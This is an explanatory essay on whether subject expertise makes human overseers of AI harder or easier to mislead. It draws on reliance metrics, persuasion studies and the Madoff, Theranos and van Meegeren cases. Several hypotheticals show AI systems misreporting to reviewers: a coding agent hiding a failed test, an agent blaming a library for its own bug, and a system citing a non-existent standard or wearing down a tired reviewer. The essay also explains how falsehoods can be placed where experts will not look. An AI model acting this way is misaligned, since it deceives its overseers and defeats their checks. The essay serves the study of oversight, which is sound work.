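# Does domain expertise protect overseers from manipulation or expose them more?

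## What the question asks and who counts as an expert

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means having a person accept, reject or correct what an AI system produces. This person, called an overseer or reviewer, might be a doctor who signs off a machine's diagnosis or a programmer who approves code that a model wrote. The material they review can mislead them, by accident or by design. Researchers disagree about whether domain expertise, meaning knowledge of the subject under review, makes overseers harder or easier to mislead.

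A case from Australia shows why the answer is not obvious. In July 2025 the country's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations posted a 237-page report it had bought from the consulting firm Deloitte. According to Paoli's *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (2025), Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that the report credited a law professor there with a book outside her field. Rudge had never heard of the book, which did not exist, and immediately took it for an AI invention. Deloitte's corrected version disclosed the use of a generative AI system and also removed a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment, though the firm maintained that its findings and recommendations still stood.

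A graduate in her first month at the department, reviewing the same page, would have seen a real professor, a plausible title and a tidy footnote, and would have had no reason to stop. The specialist seems to have the advantage here, but the test was easy because the false book clashed with something Rudge already knew. If the report had instead cited a real book in support of a false claim that most welfare lawyers believe, the specialist might well have accepted it, while the graduate, who had no opinion on the matter, might well have gone to the library to check.

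An overseer's approval is useful only if it depends on whether the work is right. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists what an effective overseer needs: the power to change the outcome, an adequate understanding of the situation ("epistemic access"), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Deception takes away that understanding but leaves the overseer with the power to change the outcome. The overseer keeps approving work, and everyone downstream treats the approval as a check. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that when a person's judgement stands between a faulty system and the outcome, the system does harm only so far as it persuades that person.

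*Article 14*, the human-oversight rule of the EU's AI Act, requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. The article does not mention output chosen to influence them.

### Four things that go by the name of expertise

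People arguing about whether experts are easy to fool often conflate domain expertise, knowledge of the AI system, knowledge of how deception works, and membership in the group being overseen. A person can have any one of these without the others.

Domain expertise is distinct from knowledge of the AI system, knowledge of manipulation and ties to the developer. An amateur botanist who can name every orchid in her county has domain expertise when she checks the answers of an app that identifies plants from photographs, even if she has never used the app, has never thought about how manipulation works and belongs to no botanical organization. An independent tester who has run thousands of photographs through the app knows the AI system. He can predict that it will confuse two species in pictures taken at dusk, even though he can't identify either species himself. A stage magician knows how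 to steer an audience's attention and would notice someone else doing it, but this skill doesn't help with identifying orchids. The payroll clerk at the company that makes the app may know nothing about plants, software or manipulation, but he eats lunch with the developers and would like them to do well.

The clerk is an insider, someone who belongs to the organisation or profession under oversight, whatever he knows. The other three are outsiders. Sociologists have long disputed how membership affects what a person knows, and *Insiders and Outsiders* (Merton, 1972) discusses the question at length. Membership is easy to mistake for domain expertise because the two often occur together. Rudge, for example, knew welfare law, but he recognised the book as false because he was acquainted with a colleague's work, which is closer to what a member of a profession picks up than to anything in a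 legal textbook.

Knowledge of deception has its own literature, mostly about advertising. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, complained that theories of persuasion left out what ordinary people know about persuaders' goals and tactics, and proposed a model of how people build up and use that knowledge. *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* illustrates the idea with a restaurant listing that omits the hygiene grade. A reader without persuasion knowledge attributes the omission to an oversight or a glitch, while a reader who knows why a business might leave the grade out sees a possible tactic, even without knowing anything about kitchens.

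People who appoint overseers cannot observe knowledge directly, so they look at credentials, which are a rough guide. *Expert Status and Performance* reports workshops in which participants rated how well their peers would perform. In the first three, those ratings rose with the peers' years of experience, with correlations of about 0.5. However, *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* tested 76 people on questions about the Great Barrier Reef and found no clear difference by title, affiliation or age in either accuracy or calibration (the match between how confident people are and how often they are right). The 54 participants who had published at least one report or paper did seem better calibrated than the 22 who had not. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* describes the wider evidence on credentials as mixed. An experiment that sorts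 participants by job title may therefore be comparing status as much as knowledge.

### Honest error and manipulation

As far as anyone knows, the non-existent book in Rudge's case was an honest error, meaning a wrong output that was not chosen to mislead the reviewer. Honest errors can still be very convincing. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) argues that generative AI weakens the usual link between looking convincing and being true, because training does not directly optimise for truth. Careless human authors tend to produce work that looks careless, but a language model can make a false footnote as polished as a true one.

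Manipulation is influence chosen to produce a belief or decision by avoiding or corrupting the target's judgement. Philosophers have not settled on a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most proposals into three groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing or undermining reason, as trickery, or as pressure short of coercion. All three can occur in oversight. An AI system can write a summary that distracts the reviewer from the weak part of a piece of work, present a bad argument as a good one, or repeat its request for approval until a tired reviewer gives in. Rational persuasion, by contrast, offers evidence and reasons that the target is free to examine, so an AI system that uses a sound argument to talk a reviewer out of a mistake has not manipulated the reviewer.

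The word "chosen" is awkward when the source is a machine. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) discusses a proposal under which a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, which does not require a humanlike mind. Suppose a coding agent's summary leaves out a failed test. The omission is an honest error if the agent lost track of the test, but manipulation if it left the failure out because it predicted that a clean summary would win approval. The reviewer reads the same summary in both cases, and often nobody will be able to tell which it was.

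The distinction still matters because honest errors and deliberate falsehoods turn up in different places. Honest errors cluster where the system is weak, and a reviewer who knows the subject or the system can learn where to look. A manipulator does better to put a falsehood where the reviewer is unlikely to notice it. If welfare lawyers check references, a manipulator gets the references right and misstates something the lawyers take for granted. So a reviewer who is good at catching honest errors may not be good at catching manipulation.

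Attempting to manipulate someone is also different from succeeding. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments at Google DeepMind with 10,101 participants, in which a language model argued for one side of a question about public policy, finance or health. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how likely it was to change people's beliefs or behaviour. Finding out who is susceptible therefore requires looking at what the targets do, rather than counting the tactics in a transcript.

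### How to measure susceptibility

The usual experiment follows the judge-advisor framework described in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025). A person answers a question alone, sees the AI system's advice, and then gives a final answer. Researchers need the first answer to distinguish people the advice misled from people who were wrong from the start.

Over-reliance is accepting a machine's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) measures both using only items where the person's first answer differs from the advice. On those items, over-reliance is the share of wrong advice the person switches to, and under-reliance is the share of right advice the person does not switch to.

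Suppose a reviewer judges 100 items, each with two possible answers, with advice from an AI system. The reviewer's initial answer and the advice are both right on 55 items and both wrong on 5. On 20 items the reviewer is initially right and the advice is wrong, and on the other 20 it is the other way around. Assuming that nobody abandons an answer the advice supports, three reviewers might do as follows.

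| Reviewer | Right answers given up for wrong advice (of 20) | Right advice refused (of 20) | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Final answers right (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 4 | 14 | 20% | 70% | 77 |
| Trusting | 14 | 4 | 70% | 20% | 77 |
| Discerning | 4 | 4 | 20% | 20% | 87 |

If we counted only changes from right to wrong, the cautious reviewer would rank level with the discerning one, even though the cautious reviewer mostly refuses to change answers and so rejects good advice too. Final accuracy alone would not distinguish the cautious reviewer from the trusting one. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns about this kind of problem.

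Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates the ability to tell good from bad from the general readiness to object. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to people checking AI-assisted work. Let H be the share of wrong items to which the reviewer objects and F the share of right items to which the reviewer objects, and let z convert a proportion into a score on the normal curve. Then

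d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where d′ is sensitivity and c is the threshold for objecting. If refusing the advice counts as objecting, the cautious reviewer has H = 0.8 and F = 0.7, which gives a d′ of 0.32 and a c of −0.68. The trusting reviewer has H = 0.3 and F = 0.2, with exactly the same d′ and a c of +0.68. Neither can tell good advice from bad much better than the other, and they differ only in how readily they say no. The discerning reviewer's d′ is 1.68.

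The best threshold depends on how common errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. A manipulator can change how common errors are, so two reviewers who look equally good against honest errors can perform very differently against a manipulator. If an adversary made the advice wrong on all 75 items that each reviewer first got right, and each kept following wrong advice at their usual rate, the cautious reviewer would end up getting 15 of those items wrong and the trusting reviewer 52 or 53.

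The cautious reviewer resembles the average person in a large body of data. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled over 41,000 judgements from ten datasets, on tasks ranging from skin-cancer diagnosis to detecting fake videos. People kept a right answer 80% of the time when the advice was wrong, but took right advice only 34% of the time when their own answer was wrong. The second figure suggests that much of their resistance came from stubbornness rather than skill.

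Published rates are hard to compare because studies divide by different totals. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that AI advice misled quiz teams in only 1.7% of the cases where they began right, but those cases include ones where the advice was also right. Calculated the same way, the cautious reviewer's 20% would be about 5%. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that ten used an older method, which also counts people who were already wrong before they saw the wrong advice. By that method, the cautious reviewer's rate would be 36%. A more serious problem for any claim about experts is that 20 of the 22 studies recruited lay people or crowd workers.

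Reliance rates don't measure calibration. If the cautious and the trusting reviewer both say they are 90% sure of every final answer, both are overconfident by 13 points, and neither will know which answers to check again. To adjust their trust in an adviser, people seem to need ground-truth feedback, which means learning the right answer after each decision. When Jones and colleagues gave such feedback, participants followed an always-right assistant 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without it, participants followed the always-right assistant 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48% of the time. Many overseers work without such feedback.

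### Three views

There are three competing views of how domain expertise affects an overseer's resistance to manipulation. The first is that expertise protects overseers, because someone who knows the subject can check a claim rather than rely on how it is presented. The second is that expertise makes them more vulnerable, because it brings confidence, habits and loyalties that a manipulator can use and a newcomer lacks. The third is that resisting manipulation is a separate skill, which a person can have or lack at any level of subject knowledge. These views lead to different expectations about the clinical experiments in which doctors received wrong AI advice, and to different advice on whether overseers should be insiders, outsiders or mixed teams.

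## The view that knowing the subject protects

A reviewer who knows the subject can check a claim without relying on whoever made it. Suppose an AI system recommends a single dose of 660 milligrams of paracetamol for a child who weighs 20 kilograms. The pharmacist reviewing it knows that a dose should be at most about 15 milligrams per kilogram, so she expects 300 milligrams or less. She also notices that 660 is 2.2 times 300, and that a kilogram is 2.2 pounds. She checks the child's weight first and finds that the system has read 44 pounds as 44 kilograms. A trainee would have seen only that the multiplication was correct.

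The pharmacist worked out her own answer, compared it with the one she was given, and knew which detail to check. These steps should also make her harder to manipulate. The dose she expects comes from training that the system had no part in, so a confident tone or a claim of urgency doesn't change it. And because she decides what to check, a manipulator has to make the false answer consistent with everything she might look at, which is harder than making it look professional. Laws that require overseers to be competent are based on the same reasoning.

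### Knowledge and persuasion

The best-known psychological theory behind this view is the elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s. "Elaboration" means thinking through the arguments in a message, and knowing the subject is part of what makes people able to do it. People who are both motivated and able take what the model calls the central route, and the quality of the arguments largely determines whether they change their minds. People who lack the motivation or the ability take the peripheral route and rely on cues such as the speaker's status.

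Some of the classic experiments varied motivation but not knowledge. Macmillan's *Systematic and Heuristic Persuasion* summarises one from 1981, in which strong arguments persuaded motivated students better than weak ones did, and it made no difference whether the speaker was a Princeton professor or a high school student. For unmotivated students, the speaker's identity made a difference and the strength of the arguments did not. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, found a similar pattern with a magazine advertisement. The quality of its arguments mattered more to readers involved with the product, and a celebrity endorser mattered more to those who weren't.

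In *Retrieval of Attitude-Relevant Information From Memory* (1982), the psychologist Wendy Wood measured how many beliefs and experiences people could recall about an issue. Those who recalled more changed their opinions less when they met an opposing message, which could reflect good judgement or stubbornness. An experiment in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Preisler, 1985) helps to tell the two apart.

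The researchers gave 120 psychology students two minutes to list facts about preserving the environment and two more to list things they had done about it. One or two weeks later, the students read an interview in which a biology graduate student argued against preservation. Some read strong arguments, such as that environmental rules slow growth and cost jobs, with evidence from sources such as the *Wall Street Journal*. Others read weak arguments, such as that a nuclear war would leave no future generations to enjoy nature. Each set of arguments had a short version and a version about twice as long that added almost no information.

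The students began at about 2.2 on average, on a scale from 1 (very favourable to preservation) to 15. The table gives their opinions afterwards, as simple averages of the group means that Wood and colleagues published. Higher numbers mean the message moved the students further.

| Items the student could list | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Long message | Short message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
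| More than 6 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| 4 to 6 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Fewer than 4 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 3.9 |

The students who knew most responded to the quality of the arguments and hardly at all to their length, while those who knew least responded to length and were moved at least as much by weak arguments as by strong ones. A stubborn reader would have ignored strong and weak arguments alike, so the gap between the most knowledgeable students' responses to the two (4.0 and 2.8) is better evidence for the protective view than their overall resistance is. The students who knew least did rate the weak arguments as less valid, so they seem to have noticed the weakness and changed their minds anyway.

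In this experiment, strong arguments moved the knowledgeable students further than weak ones did, but no further than they moved everybody else, although people sometimes conclude from this research that strong arguments move experts more than novices. "Strong" meant only that test readers had found the argument convincing, and Wood and colleagues had made up the interview. A manipulator who can invent equally convincing evidence should therefore be able to move a knowledgeable reader too, unless the reader knows that the evidence is false. The theory is of little help here because, as A First Look reports, critics complain that it doesn't settle what makes an argument strong or weak.

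The experiment was also small. Among the knowledgeable students, the difference between strong and weak arguments passed the usual 5% threshold, but the test of whether the effect of argument strength varied across the three groups narrowly missed it. A seven-item questionnaire also falls far short of testing for a professional's command of a field. And because there is no right answer to how much should be preserved, nobody can say which students ended up closer to the truth.

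How much a student could say about psychological research did not predict how much the environmental message swayed them. This matters for choosing overseers because the protection seems to come from knowing the topic rather than from being knowledgeable in general. Even knowledge of the topic may not always protect. Biek, Wood and Chaiken (1996), in *Working Knowledge, Cognitive Processing, and Attitudes*, went on to study what makes knowledgeable people's thinking biased.

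### How the SEC missed Madoff

Defenders of expertise can point to Bernard Madoff, who ran a well-known share-trading firm in New York alongside an investment business that was a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money. He confessed in December 2008, after the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had received six substantive complaints about him over sixteen years.

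The SEC's Inspector General, David Kotz, investigated why nothing had come of the warnings about Madoff. His staff searched some 3.7 million e-mails and questioned 122 people. Kotz (2009) summarised the resulting August 2009 report for the Senate in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*. He found that in two investigations and three examinations, the SEC never asked an independent third party to confirm that Madoff's trades had taken place.

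The earliest chance came in 1992, when SEC staff suspected an associate of Madoff's of running a Ponzi scheme and learned that the associate had placed all the money with Madoff. They wanted records from the Depository Trust Company, which tracks who holds which securities, but got them from Madoff instead.

In 2003 a hedge fund manager wrote to the SEC to ask whether Madoff was really trading options in the volumes he claimed. (An option is a right to buy or sell something later at a fixed price.) The Washington examiners who took up the complaint instead investigated front-running, in which a broker trades for himself just before placing a customer's large order. Their supervisor, quoted by the law firm Cooley, explained that front-running "was the area of expertise for my crew". The examiners drafted a letter asking the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), an industry regulator,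 for trading data, but never sent it because they decided the data would take too long to review.

Meanwhile the SEC's New York office had begun a nearly identical examination, and neither office knew about the other's until Madoff mentioned it. During these examinations, an SEC official wrote to a financial institution through which Madoff said he cleared his trades. The institution replied that his account had no activity in the period in question. The official did not follow up, and the examiners testified that they never saw the reply.

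The most detailed complaint reached the SEC's enforcement staff in late 2005. It listed about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely". The staff doubted it almost at once and spent most of their effort on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser. They caught him in lies, asked about them and accepted his explanations. In May 2006, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Madoff's lies weren't scrutinized*, he attributed his returns to a perfect "gut feel" for when the market would rise or fall. The staff also asked NASD whether he had held any options on a particular date, learned that he had held none, and did not follow up. Madoff had thought he was finished. According to Talking Points Memo, he told Kotz that he had expected the SEC to call DTC on the Monday morning and was "astonished" when nobody did.

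Much of this looks like ignorance of the subject. Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff* describes a team made up entirely of lawyers with little experience of trading shares or options. Consultants hired by Kotz reviewed the 2004 and 2005 examinations for the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009) and found that neither team included anyone with significant experience in verifying investment returns and account balances. The SEC had such specialists in its investment-adviser group. Managers admitted that these specialists would have known to check the returns and who held the assets, but nobody asked them.

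One detail fits the protective view less well. The New York office had put off its examination to assign an examiner who supposedly understood options, but the examination still covered only front-running and the unfair allocation of profitable trades among accounts. It didn't look at the options, so knowing about them didn't help.

### How Markopolos got the right answer

Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, had written the complaint with the 30 warning signs and sent the SEC earlier versions in 2000 and 2001. He became interested in Madoff through an ordinary assignment at Rampart Investment Management in Boston, where he worked until 2004. According to Boston College's *Googled*, his supervisor asked him to study Madoff's strategy as a competitor's, and he repeatedly tried and failed to reproduce the returns.

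Madoff called his strategy a split-strike conversion. He said he bought shares from the S&P 100 index of large American companies, bought options that limited his losses if the index fell below one level, and sold options that gave up his gains if it rose above another. Between those two levels, the fund should have risen and fallen with the index. An analyst who understands this can roughly predict the strategy's returns without asking Madoff anything.

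Madoff's returns looked nothing like that. According to Time's report of his testimony, Markopolos put them at 82% of the S&P 500's with less than 22% of its risk, which works out to more than 3.7 times as much return per unit of risk. Their correlation with the market was 6%, where he had expected about 50%. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in the returns that the market could account for, which was less than half of one percent when it should have been about a quarter.

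Markopolos also knew where to look for evidence of this kind of lie. Every option contract has someone on the other side, and exchanges publish how many contracts exist. *SEC incompetence and secrecy over Madoff enrages Congress* reports that Madoff's stated positions would have been several times larger than the whole exchange-traded market for those options. Employees of another investment firm reasoned similarly in internal e-mails. They concluded that Madoff could not be trading on an exchange, because the volume was too small, and that he could not be trading privately, because nobody could plausibly be taking the other side of trades that size.

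Markopolos told Congress that he worked out the fraud in four hours (The Washington Times, 2009). His analysis included all three steps of the protective mechanism. He worked out what the returns should be, saw that Madoff's didn't match, and checked the options figures, which Madoff couldn't change. But knowledge of the subject may not fully explain his success. In *Testimony of Harry Markopolos* (2009), he gave his credentials as both chartered financial analyst and certified fraud examiner, so he knew about deception as well as options.

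### Theranos

Theranos, a blood-testing company that Elizabeth Holmes founded in 2003, is the other case people often cite. It was worth $9 billion on paper in October 2015, when the *Wall Street Journal* began to question whether its technology worked. Fortune (2015) counted one currently licensed doctor on the company's board, and six directors with no medical or technology experience whose average age was 80. Theranos did much of its testing on machines bought from other manufacturers, but Axios (2017) reported that two of the directors, the former secretary of state George Shultz and the retired admiral Gary Roughead, later testified that they had believed it ran all its tests on its own technology.

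Several people who knew the field had stayed away from Theranos. Xconomy's *Inside the House of Lies at Theranos*, a review of the journalist John Carreyrou's book on the company, recounts that Phyllis Gardner, a professor of medicine at Stanford, told the 19-year-old Holmes that her original idea would never work. Partners at MedVenture Associates, an investment firm that knew medical technology, asked Holmes technical questions she could not answer, and she walked out after about an hour. Google's venture capital firm, GV, had strong expertise in biotechnology and also passed after looking at Theranos, according to Fortune (2016).

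But Holmes did win over her chemical engineering professor, Channing Robertson, who had scientific training and plenty of opportunity to question her. A defender of expertise can fairly reply that chemical engineering is not laboratory medicine, which fits Wood's finding that knowledge protects topic by topic. But that reply is too easy if people use it every time an expert is fooled, so someone has to say beforehand which knowledge counts.

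### Does the Madoff case show that knowledge protects?

The checks that would have exposed Madoff were simple. Kotz's consultants considered confirming the trades with an independent third party the most critical step in any Ponzi investigation, and a junior clerk with a checklist could have called DTC to do it. Many of their 37 recommendations for the examination office are about procedure, such as vetting tips within 30 days and testing a sample of trades against outside records. Others are about knowledge, including a target that half the examination staff hold a professional certification within three years. This weakens the view that expertise protects overseers but doesn't refute it, because somebody has to know enough to put the right check on the list and to realise that "no options positions" is an alarming answer.

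Many professionals outside the SEC also knew enough to doubt Madoff, but their knowledge did the public little good. Kotz found that numerous private firms had looked at Madoff's account of his trading, disbelieved it and decided not to invest. The employees who analyzed the options market did so because their own firm had money with him, and the SEC found their analysis only when it came across the e-mails in a routine examination. The hedge fund manager who complained in 2003 had first looked into Madoff in 1998. Professionals had reason to keep quiet, because a firm that suspects a fraud can protect itself by staying away and has little to gain from accusing a powerful man in its own industry.

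Markopolos spoke up for eight years, but he couldn't compel Madoff to produce documents. The SEC could, but its staff didn't understand what they were looking at. Expertise seems to have protected the people who had it and almost nobody else. The SEC's examinations made things worse for other investors, because Madoff told hesitant clients that the agency had looked at his business and found no fraud.

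The most serious weakness in both stories is that people chose them after the outcome was known. Markopolos is famous because he was right. Analysts who accused honest funds of fraud did not become famous, and without knowing how many there were, nobody can tell whether specialists are good at spotting frauds or just quick to suspect them. Refusals to invest are even weaker evidence. A venture capital firm that turns down 98 of every 100 companies would have had a 98% chance of turning down Theranos even if it chose at random.

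A fair test would give experts and novices the same mixture of sound and unsound material and count both kinds of mistake, as researchers have done with radiologists reading mammograms. The stories also tend to leave out the professionals who were taken in, such as Robertson and the managers of investment funds that placed their clients' money with Madoff.

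## The view that knowing the subject exposes

Suppose a programmer has warned for years that her company's payment software depends on an unreliable outside library. The software crashes because of a change that the AI system maintaining it made last week, but the system blames the library. Its report names the function she has complained about and proposes the replacement she has wanted, so she approves it in five minutes. A newly hired colleague with no opinion about the library would have had less reason to believe the report, and might have asked to see the error log.

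The false report succeeds because of what the programmer knows. This view can be right even if knowledge itself doesn't make people gullible, as long as it brings other weaknesses, such as overconfidence, a belief that manipulation only works on other people, or expectations that a deceiver can satisfy.

### Claiming to know what doesn't exist

Chris Rudge caught the invented book in Deloitte's report because he had never heard of it and concluded that it didn't exist. People who feel they know a subject often claim to recognize things that don't exist. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) asked people to rate their knowledge of personal finance and then their familiarity with 15 financial terms, three of which were invented, including "pre-rated stocks" and "annualized credit". The more highly people rated their own financial knowledge, the more they claimed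 to know about the invented terms, even after the researchers controlled for participants' actual knowledge.

Psychologists call this overclaiming. The link between feeling knowledgeable and overclaiming also appeared in other subjects, such as biology, and remained even when people were warned that some of the terms were fake. To find out whether feeling knowledgeable causes overclaiming, the researchers gave some people an easy geography quiz and others a hard one. Those who took the easy quiz were more likely to say they had heard of places that don't exist.

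If an AI system justifies a design by citing a safety standard that doesn't exist, a reviewer who feels she ought to know the standard may accept the citation without checking it, while a newcomer would look it up.

The easy quiz made people feel like experts without teaching them any geography, so we can learn little from it about real experts. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024) later separated actual knowledge from self-rated knowledge in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*. People who knew more overclaimed less, and people who thought they knew more overclaimed more. The link between actual knowledge and less overclaiming was stronger among people who rated themselves highly. The person most at risk is therefore someone who feels like an expert but isn't one, such as a specialist who has moved into a neighbouring field or a manager whose knowledge is ten years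 old.

A related claim is that experts feel entitled to stop listening. Ottati, Price and colleagues (2015), in *When self-perceptions of expertise increase closed-minded cognition*, call this earned dogmatism. Their example, quoted in *Closed-minded Experts* (2017), is a seminar on cancer, where social norms require a layperson to listen and learn but allow a cancer researcher to be more dogmatic. In one of their experiments, described in Business Insider's *There's a surprising danger to becoming an expert in your field*, 50 people recruited online took either an easy or a difficult test of general knowledge, and those who took the easy test then described themselves as less open-minded.

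The evidence is weak because each group had only about 25 people, and it has not held up well. When the psychologist Robert Calin-Jageman repeated the experiments in 2018, the effect appeared with only some of the methods for making people feel expert. The experiments also leave out the years of making mistakes and being corrected that real expertise usually requires, and those years may make people more open-minded. Closed-mindedness is also not always a disadvantage for an overseer, since a reviewer who refuses to listen is hard to persuade of anything, true or false.

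### How often experts' estimates contain the truth

A better way to test whether people are overconfident is to ask them for ranges. If someone gives ten ranges and is 90% sure that each contains the right number, about nine of them should. For most people, only three to six do.

McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, gave the same 40 questions to 43 information technology (IT) professionals and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego. Half the questions were about the IT industry and half were about the university, so each group served as the experts on one set and the novices on the other. This cancelled out most other differences between experts and novices. For each question, participants gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the answer.

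When the answer was a percentage, experts' ranges contained the truth 44% of the time and novices' ranges 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. The experts knew more, and the midpoints of their ranges were closer to the truth, but their ranges were also narrower, which offset this advantage. When the answer was a quantity, such as the number of undergraduates, the experts' ranges were about as narrow as the novices' and contained the truth more often (43% against 36%).

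So confidence kept pace with knowledge on one kind of question and lagged behind it on the other. Neither result shows that experts are more overconfident than novices. Earlier studies reviewed by McKenzie and colleagues had mixed results. Graduate students in finance were more overconfident than undergraduates when forecasting share prices, professional currency forecasters did no better or worse than novices, and auditors were only slightly overconfident, with 93% of the true values falling inside ranges they were 98% sure of. But the auditors had received detailed training in giving such estimates, and the study had no novices for comparison. *Are experts overconfident?*, a review of research from several disciplines, also found studies on both sides.

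The experts' narrow ranges could even make them better overseers if false figures were scattered at random. Suppose a reviewer objects to any reported percentage outside her own range. At the rates in the experiment, an expert would object to 56% of true figures and a novice to 59%, both dreadful rates. But fewer of the randomly scattered false figures would fall within the expert's narrower range and get through. A manipulator, though, would put false figures where the expert expected the truth to be.

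The clearest danger in these results is that people who rely on experts may trust them too much. When McKenzie and colleagues showed 136 other students the percentage questions, the students predicted that experts' ranges would contain the truth 75% of the time and novices' ranges 48%. They overestimated the experts by 31 points and the novices by only 7. An expert's approval may therefore discourage further checks more than it should, even if the expert is no easier to fool than anyone else.

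According to *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, a lot of practice with immediate and unambiguous feedback reduces overconfidence, but such feedback is rare. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but overseers often don't find out whether they were right, so their undetected mistakes will feel like successes.

### Believing that manipulation works on other people

People who think they can't be fooled have little reason to take precautions. Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues (2002), in *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*, taught students to distinguish advertisements that used a genuine authority from those that used a fake one, such as an actor dressed as a professional. The training worked best when the researchers first showed the students that a deceptive advertisement had fooled them. Telling students that anyone can be fooled had less effect, presumably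 because they thought the warning applied to other people.

Experiments on online fraud found the same belief. Reynolds (2020), in *We think we're better than others at avoiding online scams*, describes work by Cox and colleagues at New York University, who showed 12 phishing emails to 146 people. Some participants predicted how likely they were to do what each email asked, while others predicted this for a fellow student of the same age and gender. Everyone also saw how often similar students had fallen for each email, 37.3% in one case.

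Participants thought they were less likely to comply with the emails than a similar student. The difference disappeared when the researchers presented the same emails as legitimate, so participants weren't just claiming to be less active online. In a later experiment with 160 participants, eye tracking showed that people looked at the true rates less when predicting their own behaviour than when predicting someone else's. They didn't realise they were doing this.

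The researchers measured what people predicted, not whether they clicked, so we don't know whether the most confident participants were the most likely to be fooled. The participants were also ordinary students, not experts. If they already believe that manipulation works mainly on others, that belief may have nothing to do with expertise.

Doctors are a more relevant case, because they know far more about drugs than most people do and drug companies spend heavily on persuading them. Steinman, Shlipak and McPhee (2001), in *Of Principles and Pens*, surveyed doctors training in internal medicine. While 61% said drug companies' promotions did not influence their own prescribing, only 16% thought other doctors were equally unaffected. Many of them must have been wrong about themselves or about their colleagues.

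*The Effects of Pharmaceutical Firm Enticements on Physician Prescribing Patterns* (Orlowski and Wateska, 1992) tracked a hospital's use of two drugs before and after the manufacturers flew some of its doctors to all-expenses-paid symposia at holiday resorts. Most of the doctors who went believed that the trip would not change their prescribing. Average use of one drug then rose from 81 units to 272, and use of the other rose from 34 to 87. There was no comparable change at large hospitals nationally.

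This is good evidence that experts can misjudge their own resistance, though sound information at the symposia may have caused some of the increase. It doesn't show that knowing about drugs made the doctors easier to influence, because they weren't compared with people who knew less but had the same power to prescribe. The companies invited doctors because doctors choose the drugs. People who make decisions will attract more attempts at manipulation, whatever they know. An expert who resists 95 out of 100 attempts is fooled five times, while a novice who resists 8 out of 10 is fooled only twice, even though each attempt is four times as likely to work on the novice.

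### The Vermeer that experts were waiting for

The case of Han van Meegeren, a Dutch portrait painter who forged old masters, shows how a deceiver can use an expert's expectations. In September 1937 a lawyer brought a large painting of Christ and his disciples at Emmaus to Abraham Bredius, a leading authority on Dutch art. Van Meegeren had told the lawyer, an unsuspecting friend, that it was by the seventeenth-century painter Johannes Vermeer. According to Essential Vermeer, Bredius had some doubts at first but then accepted it as genuine. In the *Burlington Magazine*, a respected art journal, he called it "quite different from all his other paintings and yet every inch a Vermeer".

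Vermeer left fewer than 40 known paintings, mostly quiet domestic interiors. Specialists would have compared a new interior with the real ones in museums, which was what they did best. Van Meegeren instead forged a religious scene from early in Vermeer's career, a period from which very little survives. Richardson (1950), in *The Van Meegeren affair*, explains that Vermeer scholars of the 1930s already believed in a lost series of pictures for a secret religious society. They also theorized that Vermeer had travelled to Italy and been influenced by Caravaggio, and the *Emmaus* resembled a Caravaggio in its composition. Van Meegeren added a white jug, broken bread and the blues and yellows familiar from Vermeer's later work.

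He prepared for the physical checks as well. Alcohol dissolves oil paint that hasn't had decades to harden, so he mixed his pigments with a synthetic resin and baked the canvas. He scraped most of the paint off a genuine old picture, painted over what was left, and made up a family history to explain where the work had been.

The way the painting fitted the Italian theory would have been good evidence if forgers had known nothing about the theory. The odds that it was genuine, after noticing the fit, are

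odds after = odds before × P(fit if genuine) / P(fit if forged)

where P stands for probability. Suppose an expert begins with even odds and thinks that a genuine early Vermeer has an 80% chance of fitting the theory, while a forgery has a 10% chance because most forgers would copy the famous interiors. Noticing the fit multiplies the odds by eight and raises the probability that the painting is genuine from 50% to 89%. But a forger who has read the same articles can make the fit all but certain. The odds then shrink by a fifth, and the probability falls to 44%. A viewer who had never heard of the theory would have stayed at 50%.

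The expert's mistake in this example is the 10%, which is an assumption about forgers. Knowing more about Vermeer doesn't correct that assumption, and a forger can read a theory published in a journal as easily as anyone else.

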